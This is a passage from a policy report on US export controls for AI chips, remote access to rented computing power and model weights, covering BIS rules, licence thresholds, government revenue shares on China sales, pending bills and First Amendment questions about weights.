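Buyers may also distrust chips that send information to the American government. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, argues that verification would help American sales overall. It says that without verification, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. This argument holds only if BIS loosens its rules for chips it can check.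 Under the June text, Commerce would recommend ways to do so but would not have to adopt them.

### Easier terms for chips with security features

Under a conditional control, BIS would restrict ordinary chips more tightly than chips with approved security features, so that designers who added the features could sell more.

Burga uses a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, as an example. The exception let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Smugglers could set up many shell companies, each with its own allowance, for as little as a few thousand dollars each. Burga would cut the allowance in higher-risk countries to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, and restore the full amount only for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

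At Burga's price of $25,000 per chip, the certificate would let a designer sell a single customer another $37.5 million of chips each year without a licence. The government would pay nothing, and if no designer applied, the control would be tighter.

To get a certificate, the designer would have to prove to BIS and its partner agencies that a chip model either lets officials check its location regularly or loses much of its usefulness when someone moves or misuses it. Either feature would have to resist tampering. CNAS describes two ways to limit a chip's usefulness. One restricts fast connections to a set number of chips, so a buyer cannot combine thousands of them to train a frontier model. The other makes the chip use up a digital licence as it works and slow down or stop when the licence runs out.

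The exporter would report to BIS on whether the chips still met the terms and would have to disclose any successful tampering immediately. If BIS found that a security feature no longer worked, it could revoke the certificate. Later shipments would then fall under the lower limit, but BIS could not recover the chips already delivered. Burga would therefore not use such certificates to allow sales to China or Russia, whose governments have the resources to defeat the features.

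BIS has used this approach before. In 2016 it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a set standard, and the large American cloud companies now sell services that meet that standard. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS also invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt such chips. But secure limits on AI training are not yet a mature technology, as encryption was in 2016. Burga would therefore let BIS judge each application against general security goals, since BIS can't write precise specifications for features that don't exist yet. Designers would have more freedom, but they would have to invest without knowing exactly what BIS will accept.

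### Approving a data centre instead of each shipment

A data centre that buys chips every few months may need a new licence each time. Under BIS's validated end-user programme, officials examine the buyer once, and suppliers can then ship approved items to it without individual licences. The programme dates from 2007, and in October 2024 BIS opened it to data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries.

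An applicant must disclose its owners, its current and expected customers, its suppliers, and its plans for physical and network security. It must also agree to inspections by American officials, keep records and send BIS regular reports. The End-user Review Committee, which also approves chip designers, decides on the application. The host government may also have to give assurances. These terms let officials ask where the chips are and also who is renting the computing power, which a location check misses.

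The AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into one version for companies operating worldwide and another for single countries. Applicants for the national version had to show they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country, and BIS named delay-based location checks as one way to do it. Burga considers this the clearest case so far of BIS attaching a security condition to chip exports.

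Inspections work poorly when the owner can prepare for them. CNAS describes a smuggling case in which a shell company in Malaysia ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. An unannounced second inspection a month later would have had a much better chance of catching the company. Rehman raises a similar problem with the Chip Security Act, which would allow "periodic" audits without requiring that any be random or at short notice.

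If an approved buyer breaks the terms, BIS can suspend or revoke its status and bring an enforcement case. BIS can also withdraw approval when the buyer has done nothing wrong. In August 2025 it announced that it would end the validated status that Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China had relied on to import American equipment. Neither company had been accused of a violation, and Washington later replaced the open-ended status with annual approvals. This power lets BIS respond when circumstances change, but a data-centre investor planning for ten years or more has to account for the risk of losing approval.

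### Agreements with buyers' governments

For the largest projects, the United States has negotiated with the buyer's government. In May 2025 it announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, centred on a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to align their national security rules with American ones and to prevent diversion. They also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

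Commerce checks those requirements through the companies' reports and the terms of their licences. Its main leverage is its control over future shipments. The operator of a campus that needs hundreds of thousands of chips over several years has a strong reason to keep the US government satisfied, at least until the last batch arrives. An investment promise is harder to enforce because no export rule defines when a government has broken it.

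President Trump created the **American AI Exports Program** by executive order in July 2025 to increase sales. He told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can help selected groups with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The order does not waive any licence requirement. Companies that violate export controls face the usual penalties, and those that fail to deliver what they proposed may lose the government's support.

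Supporters see these arrangements as a way to keep other countries using American technology and to get something in return for access to it. But a buyer with a large investment budget may receive chips that a safer buyer without one does not. Officials could reduce that risk by setting the security terms first and negotiating over investment only with buyers that have met them.

### The government's share of chip sales to China

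In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China in return for export licences. The legal basis was weak. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports under that clause. ECRA also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The administration could answer that the companies agreed to pay voluntarily, but a company that needs a licence is not in a strong position to refuse. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to implement the arrangement.

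The administration used a different method for the more powerful H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The following month, BIS moved such chips to case-by-case review and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before export. Most are made in Taiwan, so they now have to enter the United States on their way to China. The president then imposed a 25% tariff on them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him restrict imports that threaten national security. The government thus collects its 25% as an import duty when the chips arrive.

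This is a firmer legal basis because the Constitution allows duties on imports. A court might still ask whether the charge is really a tax on exports, since the chips enter the country only because the export rule requires it. Nvidia is the obvious company to bring that case, but it has little reason to sue the government that issues its licences.

The January rule also requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not cause shortages for American customers, and it limits total shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold in the United States. The buyer must have procedures to stop unauthorised remote use and may not use the chips for military purposes. BIS relies on the laboratory to confirm the chip's performance and largely on the companies to confirm the rest. BIS can revoke the licence and impose penalties if an exporter gives false information or breaks a licence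 condition, while customs officials handle unpaid tariffs.

Supporters of the H200 sales can argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia while the United States withholds its best chips and earns some revenue. But the 25% tariff does not make an H200 safer in Chinese hands, so it does not solve the problem if the chip is too dangerous to sell. If the chip is safe, the security case for the tariff is hard to see. The tariff also makes it harder for American officials to persuade the Netherlands or Japan to give up their own sales for security reasons.

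*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case in early December 2026. The defence bill would limit how far a president can extend such deals. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports.

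## Controls on renting computing power

From October 2022 until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. The American chip rules covered exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export of any of these.

### Why renting was not an export

BIS explained its view in advisory opinions, letters telling a company how the EAR apply to a transaction it has described. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. The customer sends data to the provider's machines and gets back a result, but the machines don't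 move, so the provider exports nothing. If the result is itself controlled technology, such as a missile design, the customer is the exporter.

Another law firm's alert, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), traces how BIS extended this reasoning. In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data. In the 2014 opinion, BIS found that letting people use software over a network was not an export of the software as long as they could not download it. Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with letting the subscription software industry grow quickly, since a company did not have to treat every customer's login as a possible export.

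BIS wrote these opinions for particular companies, years before anyone needed thousands of chips to train a language model. They had a much larger effect after 2022, when a Chinese company needed a licence to receive a single A100 but could use thousands of them in Malaysia without a licence if someone else owned them. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that BIS's guidance of May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. A Malaysian owner could still rent its chips to a Chinese company.

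By August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Chinese companies could see that a restriction was likely, and on 12 November Reuters reported that they were hurrying to secure capacity overseas. Three unnamed people told Reuters that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in foreign capacity and that other companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). BIS released its rule four days after the Reuters report.

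### What triggers a licence under the new rule

BIS presents the remote access rule as a way to treat rented chips more like shipped ones. The rule adds an end-use control to the EAR at 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country in Group D:5.

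The control covers both tiers of AI chip in entry 3A090, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also covers computers that contain these chips, related software and technology, and products in the ".z" paragraphs, which include servers that exporters would otherwise classify by their encryption features. Morrison Foerster point out that companies cannot rely on the *de minimis* test, so an American chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger machine, however small its share of that machine.

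"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, and the test applies at the time of the transaction. For example, a server maker that sells 2,000 H100s to an operator in Malaysia can hardly claim ignorance if the operator has already announced a contract with Alibaba. If the operator has no customers yet, the server maker has to ask whom the operator expects to serve, and will rely heavily on the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

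The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered, but a French company's office in Beijing is not. A Singaporean company in which a Chinese fund holds 30% would probably not be covered if its ultimate parent is in Singapore, although the investment is a reason for the operator to look more closely. The rule also covers access through a middleman, so an operator that leases chips to a reseller has to find out who the reseller's customers are.

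BIS will consider applications case by case. It still generally presumes it will deny licenses to ship Nvidia's best chips to China, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of renting a Blackwell chip in Malaysia than of importing one.

### How much computing power a customer can rent without a licence

The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Reaching that threshold takes fewer chips as they improve. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 B200s are enough.

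A laboratory could rent 760 H100s without a licence and train a model of the same class as DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, but it would be slow. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. On 760 H800s, the same run would take about five months. Leading laboratories now use far more computing power.

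An obvious way around the threshold is to split an order. The rule anticipates this by adding together the computing power in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Take a laboratory in Beijing that wants 3,000 H100s:

| Arrangement | TPP that counts towards the threshold | Licence needed? |
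|---|---|---|
| One data centre with 3,000 chips | 47.4 million | Yes |
| Four linked data centres with 750 chips each | 47.4 million | Yes |
| Four unconnected data centres with 750 chips each | 11.85 million at each | No |

The unconnected sites could belong to four unrelated operators. Each operator would see a customer just under the limit, and only the customer would know the total.

Whether the split is worthwhile depends on what the laboratory is doing. A large training run needs fast connections between chips. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its server, much more than a shared connection between cities could provide. Engineers can train across distant sites by exchanging results less often, but this is harder and may be slower. Connecting the sites might also turn them into linked data centres, possibly without their operators' knowledge.

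Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions, is much easier to split. Each copy of a large model typically needs dozens of chips rather than hundreds, and the copies do not have to communicate. Small experiments and generating data for later training are also easy to split. The threshold therefore limits large training runs more than a laboratory's other uses of its chips.

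It is less clear how an operator should count several Chinese customers at one site. If three unrelated companies each rent 300 H100s, none exceeds the threshold, but their combined 14.2 million TPP does. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power provided to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies". The firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and lists how to add up TPP among the issues companies should raise with BIS. A cautious operator would count the three customers together until BIS clarifies the point.

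### What happens to chips already in a data centre

The rule licenses the movement or transfer of AI chips, and renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule too broadly, as treating remote access to the chips as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position but not entirely overturned it.

BIS can still control many chips that never move again, because the EAR count a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer within a foreign country. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, and in 2027 decides to rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. The chips stay in the same racks, but their end use has changed, so the operator needs a licence, even if it bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export.

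Operators that were already serving the laboratory before November 2026 are in a different position, because the use of their chips has not changed. The rule gives them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

That threat will matter most to operators that want to expand, because they need a supplier for the next generation of Nvidia chips. An operator that has finished building and intends to run its present chips until they are obsolete has less to lose. BIS can also add an operator to the Entity List, which may make it hard to obtain spare parts. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

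The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because when a company in Beijing rents chips in Virginia, nobody exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials can inspect those sites and serve court orders on their operators, which is much harder in Malaysia. But a Chinese model trained in Virginia is as capable as one trained in Malaysia, so this is a large gap if the aim is to deny China computing power.

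### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented, for how long and who pays. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic, which give some indication of what the chips are being used for. In a large training run, hundreds of chips typically work near full capacity for weeks and exchange a lot of data. When a customer is serving a model to the public, requests arrive from outside and usually rise and fall with the time of day.

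These signs are only suggestive, and a cloud company often cannot check them by looking at the customer's programs or data. Many AI customers rent whole machines and install their own software. Some chips can encrypt the data in their memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. A landlord that supplies only the building, power and cooling knows even less about how the machines are used.

The EAR give customers another reason to keep their data private. The 2016 exemption for encrypted data covers unclassified controlled technology on foreign cloud servers, as long as the customer does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. Latham & Watkins explain that an export occurs only when the customer gives a foreign person the means to read the data, such as a password or decryption key. Encryption protects the data from the cloud company's foreign staff, but makes it harder for the company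 to learn what the customer is working on.

Section 744.24 depends mostly on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, which an operator can investigate. But the exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shop displays or the posts a social network shows, depends on purpose. BIS exempted these systems because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

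Some of the Chinese companies with the greatest need for recommender systems also develop large AI models. Alibaba runs online shops and makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips. If Alibaba rented 2,000 H100s for product recommendations and used half of them to train a language model at night, the operator might notice a change in network traffic but could struggle to prove what caused it. Newer recommender systems use some of the same methods as language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The operator can write the permitted use into the contract and ask the customer to certify compliance, but it still relies on the customer to answer honestly.

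### Making cloud companies identify their customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed a know-your-customer rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule would have required these companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who owned or controlled them, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would have had to collect information including names, addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses from which customers connected. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's work could train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

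The proposal would have given officials information without requiring a licence for each customer, although Commerce could then have restricted particular accounts or customers from particular countries. It would have been useful for overseeing the American data centres that § 744.24 does not cover, but would have done little about an independent operator in Malaysia that did not resell an American company's services.

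BIS had not adopted the proposal when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the duty to report AI training. The identity checks came from an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

A narrower know-your-customer requirement does apply to chips that BIS licenses for sale to China under its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). The company that receives the chips must screen its own customers. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s therefore may not rent them to a military customer that was barred from receiving them directly. The American exporter would have difficulty checking this, since the chips, the cloud company and the customer may all be in China.

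The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would rely on voluntary reporting by cloud companies. This is cheaper for companies than a licence requirement and could give officials useful tips. But the companies most likely to report are those that already screen their customers carefully, and an operator that earns most of its revenue from a suspicious customer has a strong financial incentive not to report it.

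Identity checks work best against customers that use their own names. A front company can present a genuine registration certificate and a local director. Asking where its money comes from may reveal more, because a new firm with two employees cannot easily explain how it pays several million dollars a month for chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS direct authority over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government control and license, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction over a network, from a different location than the item. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

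With this authority, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, regardless of when the operator bought its chips or whether their use had changed. BIS could also cover data centres in the United States, because items there are already subject to the EAR. The bill's definition includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", so a cloud company that failed to make reasonable checks might be responsible even if it lacked knowledge as the EAR defines it.

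The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote regulations setting out which items, customers and uses need a licence. BIS could limit the regulations to AI chips, but Latham & Watkins warn that the authority is broad enough to include many other items subject to the EAR. That could reopen the question BIS settled for online software in 2014. The Senate's version gives a better idea of what its sponsors have in mind, because it mentions the training of models that could help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights.

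The House passed an earlier version of the Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and in March 2026 it was waiting for action by the Senate Banking Committee. In early December Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act among upcoming legislation. It is not one of the three chip bills in the annual defence bill, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

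Dave McCormick, one of the Senate sponsors, has argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely. BIS avoided that problem in November by regulating the hardware. This let it act without waiting for Congress, but it left out American data centres and gave BIS only indirect leverage over rentals already under way.

### Early effects on the market

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip, that sum would rent about 480,000 chips for a year. The figure dates from only 16 days after the rule took effect, and it combines cancelled business with business that may resume once BIS grants a licence. Some of it may also result from the separate licence requirement for shipments to five countries.

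Operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Those in Southeast Asia may find this difficult, because the five-country licence requirement also covers resale to local companies. The requirement generally exempts American buyers, so American cloud companies could buy the chips at a discount.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them on chips overseas. Inference is easier than training to divide among small, unconnected sites, so the overseas computing could stay below the rule's threshold. The laboratories would then depend more on Huawei's chips, licensed H200s and smuggled hardware for their largest training runs.

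In one Rhodium Group scenario, the United States enforces its remote access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for H200 sales to China. Rhodium estimates that American computing capacity would then be 12 times China's in 2027, instead of 6 times, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad as part of China's capacity. If American capacity were the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power under the stricter controls. This is roughly consistent with Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips supply almost half of China's AI computing power, although the scenario also removes the H200s. Because the scenario combines three measures, it does not show how much the remote access rule would achieve alone.

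In Rhodium's other scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies. The American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 times by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. Under strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 ranges from 5 times if Chinese chip production grows quickly to 17 times if it grows slowly. By then, China's domestic chip production may matter more than how many chips its companies can rent abroad. BIS could move towards either scenario without changing § 744.24, because it can approve or refuse rentals from American operators case by case.

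## Controls on exporting model weights

An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Smuggling the chips that trained it requires moving truckloads of hardware, but someone who gains access to the file can send a copy abroad over a network. The owner may not notice, because the original is still there.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, explains why weights matter more than the rest of a model. Rivals can often read about a model's design or work it out, but the model produces meaningless output without trained weights. Training new weights takes thousands of chips and several months. Whoever holds the weights can also remove safeguards more easily, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with weapons. BIS worried that a single leak could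 give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer of such an "open-weight" model cannot recall it, and that users can get round its safeguards with fine-tuning, a short period of further training. The developer also has nothing left to withhold from users, whereas a chip supplier that discovers a customer has lied can refuse the next order.

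### Classification 4E091

In January 2025 BIS created the only general export control on model weights, under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations and required a licence to send them to any country. BIS set the threshold that high because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the threshold was roughly double the computation used for the most advanced models of the time, so the control was aimed at the next generation.

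BIS favoured 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies with headquarters in those places or the United States could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, provided they had specified security measures in place. For most other transfers, BIS would presume denial. These examples assume an American laboratory with a closed model above the threshold:

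| What the laboratory does | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Stores the weights in its own data centre in India | No licence, if the security measures are in place |
| Sells a copy to a German carmaker for use in Germany | No licence, if the security measures are in place |
| Sells a copy to an Indian bank | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Sends a copy to the German carmaker's office in China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
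| Lets the Indian bank use the model over a network | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for the whole world | No licence |

The last row seems inconsistent with the third. BIS reasoned that open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". For instance, independent researchers use open-weight models to study safety, and small companies have built leading translation software on them. BIS relied partly on a July 2024 report by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. That agency assessed the risks specific to open weights, separately from those of AI in general, and advised against restricting open weights at that time, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

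Companies could also fine-tune a published model without bringing it under the control. The allowance was 2 × 10^25 additional operations, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. For example, if a company took a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 1.5 × 10^25 of its own, the total would exceed 10^26, but the new weights would stay exempt. The allowance was generous, since 2 × 10^25 operations is about six times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

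A closed model was also exempt if it was no more capable than the best published one, since there is little reason to steal a model when one at least as good is free. The control would therefore cover fewer closed models whenever anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, published a stronger model. By 2026 Chinese and American models were "closing in on parity", according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so if BIS had kept 4E091, it might have had few models left to control.

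The control reached foreign developers through a new foreign direct product rule, which covered weights trained abroad on restricted chips. A French laboratory that used Nvidia chips in France would have needed an American licence to sell closed weights above the threshold to an Indian bank, even if it had finished the training on other hardware. BIS also warned American cloud companies to ask questions when the US subsidiary of a company from outside the favoured group rented chips to train such a model, since the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent abroad.

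Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025 and to meet its security terms for weights by January 2026. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid what Morrison Foerster calls protests from industry and American allies. BIS deleted 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It can still send a developer an "is informed" letter, as it did in June 2026 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

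### What 10^26 operations measures

The threshold counts the arithmetic a developer does while training a model. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

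If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. A laboratory with 30,000 H100s would finish in a little over three months. A laboratory renting 760, the most the remote access rule allows without a licence, would need more than ten years.

A major advantage of counting operations is that developers set their computing budgets before training starts, so they know in advance whether a model will need a licence. By contrast, nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, and experts may disagree about the results. BIS called computation a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

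The proxy is weaker for distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another model, sometimes obtained through a hosted service. A small "student" model can gain much of a larger model's capability with a fraction of the computation. BIS counted the computation for all of the student's own training, including fine-tuning, but excluded "the collection and curation" of training data, so the computation used to generate that data with the larger model would probably not have counted.

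Better algorithms have a similar effect. BIS acknowledged that closed-model developers had already found ways to get more capability from the same computing resources. If such improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, well below the threshold. BIS would have had to write a new rule to cover such models, because the exemption for models weaker than the best published one could only narrow the control.

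Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation after training, for example by having the model reason at length before replying, or write a hundred solutions and pick the best. The training threshold does not count this computation, so two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do for a user with plenty of chips. This makes the threshold less useful but controls on chips more useful, because anyone who obtains the weights still needs hardware to get the best results from them.

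A fixed count of training operations also misses specialised models, which can be far smaller than a general chatbot. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. The 10^26 threshold was a defensible rough way to pick out the largest general models of 2025, but a poor lasting measure of danger. A regulator that used it again would need to revise it often and add tests of what models can do.

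### Where controls can still affect open-weight models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". By his argument, a control's effect depends heavily on when it applies between a model's training and its use.

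Before a model's weights are published, a government can restrict the chips and rented computing power that the developer needs for training. These restrictions are as effective for open-weight models as for closed ones. Requiring a licence to export the weights themselves is much less effective for open-weight models. It could stop a private sale, but a developer that plans to give its model away doesn't need to sell it, and American law generally treats published technology as outside the EAR.

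A government's last opportunity to control a model's weights is just before release, when it could require safety tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants mandatory testing for sufficiently powerful models, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying of models, all of which would take effect before the weights are released. The law firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors. The United States has so far left open-weight models out of its own risk review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the review should cover them. An American test would not bind Chinese laboratories, but Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight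 AI Models* (2026) reports that China was weighing its own export restrictions on open-weight models.

Once a model's weights are published, officials could order an American website to take down the file, but thousands of people might already have copies. Hardware still limits large-scale use. One copy of a large model can run on a server or two, each with eight data-centre chips, but a popular service needs many copies. A Chinese company with few good chips can download the best open-weight model and still be unable to serve it to 100 million users. The hardware limit does little to stop a small group seeking help with a weapon, because the group may need only one copy.

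Chip controls can limit how widely a restricted country uses open-weight models, but controls on weights can do almost nothing about models already published. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. He could be right even if the controls still deny China a good deal of computing power.

The US government's position on open-weight models has shifted. In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026, Uren reported signals from both the US and Chinese governments that they planned to restrict such models.

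### Are model weights speech?

If the American government tried to require licences for publishing model weights, it would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when the EAR required a licence to post encryption source code online and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement was an unlawful "prior restraint", meaning a demand for official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

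*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code. People write source code partly for one another to read, whereas weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine, and people don't learn ideas by reading them. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

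That claim depends on whose speech is involved. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* observes that a chatbot may name Paul as the best Beatle even when neither its user nor anyone at the company that made it agrees, so its answer is hard to see as one person communicating with another. The essay accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein has the better argument about most commercial transfers, since a company that sends a file to a customer's server is mainly delivering a working product. The case for protection is stronger when a researcher publishes weights for others to study.

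A licensing scheme could be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge even if weights are not speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but it also classifies restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. 4E091 avoided the hardest cases by exempting published weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the legal question unsettled but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections. The usual American standard for such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. It requires officials to decide quickly and, if they want to forbid publication, to go to court, prove their case and get a prompt ruling.

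BIS's ordinary licensing system would have difficulty meeting that standard. A presumption of denial leaves the applicant to argue for permission, and ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of court review. Congress could write a separate procedure for weights, with a fixed deadline and a judge who can see classified evidence. However, if officials missed the deadline and the developer published a dangerous model, a court could not reverse the release, whereas it could correct a wrongly blocked release a few months later.

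### Protecting weights from theft

A ban on transfer prohibits developers from sending their weights abroad. Most developers of closed models already have a strong commercial reason not to do this, and a ban does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. A duty to protect weights from theft addresses that threat more directly.

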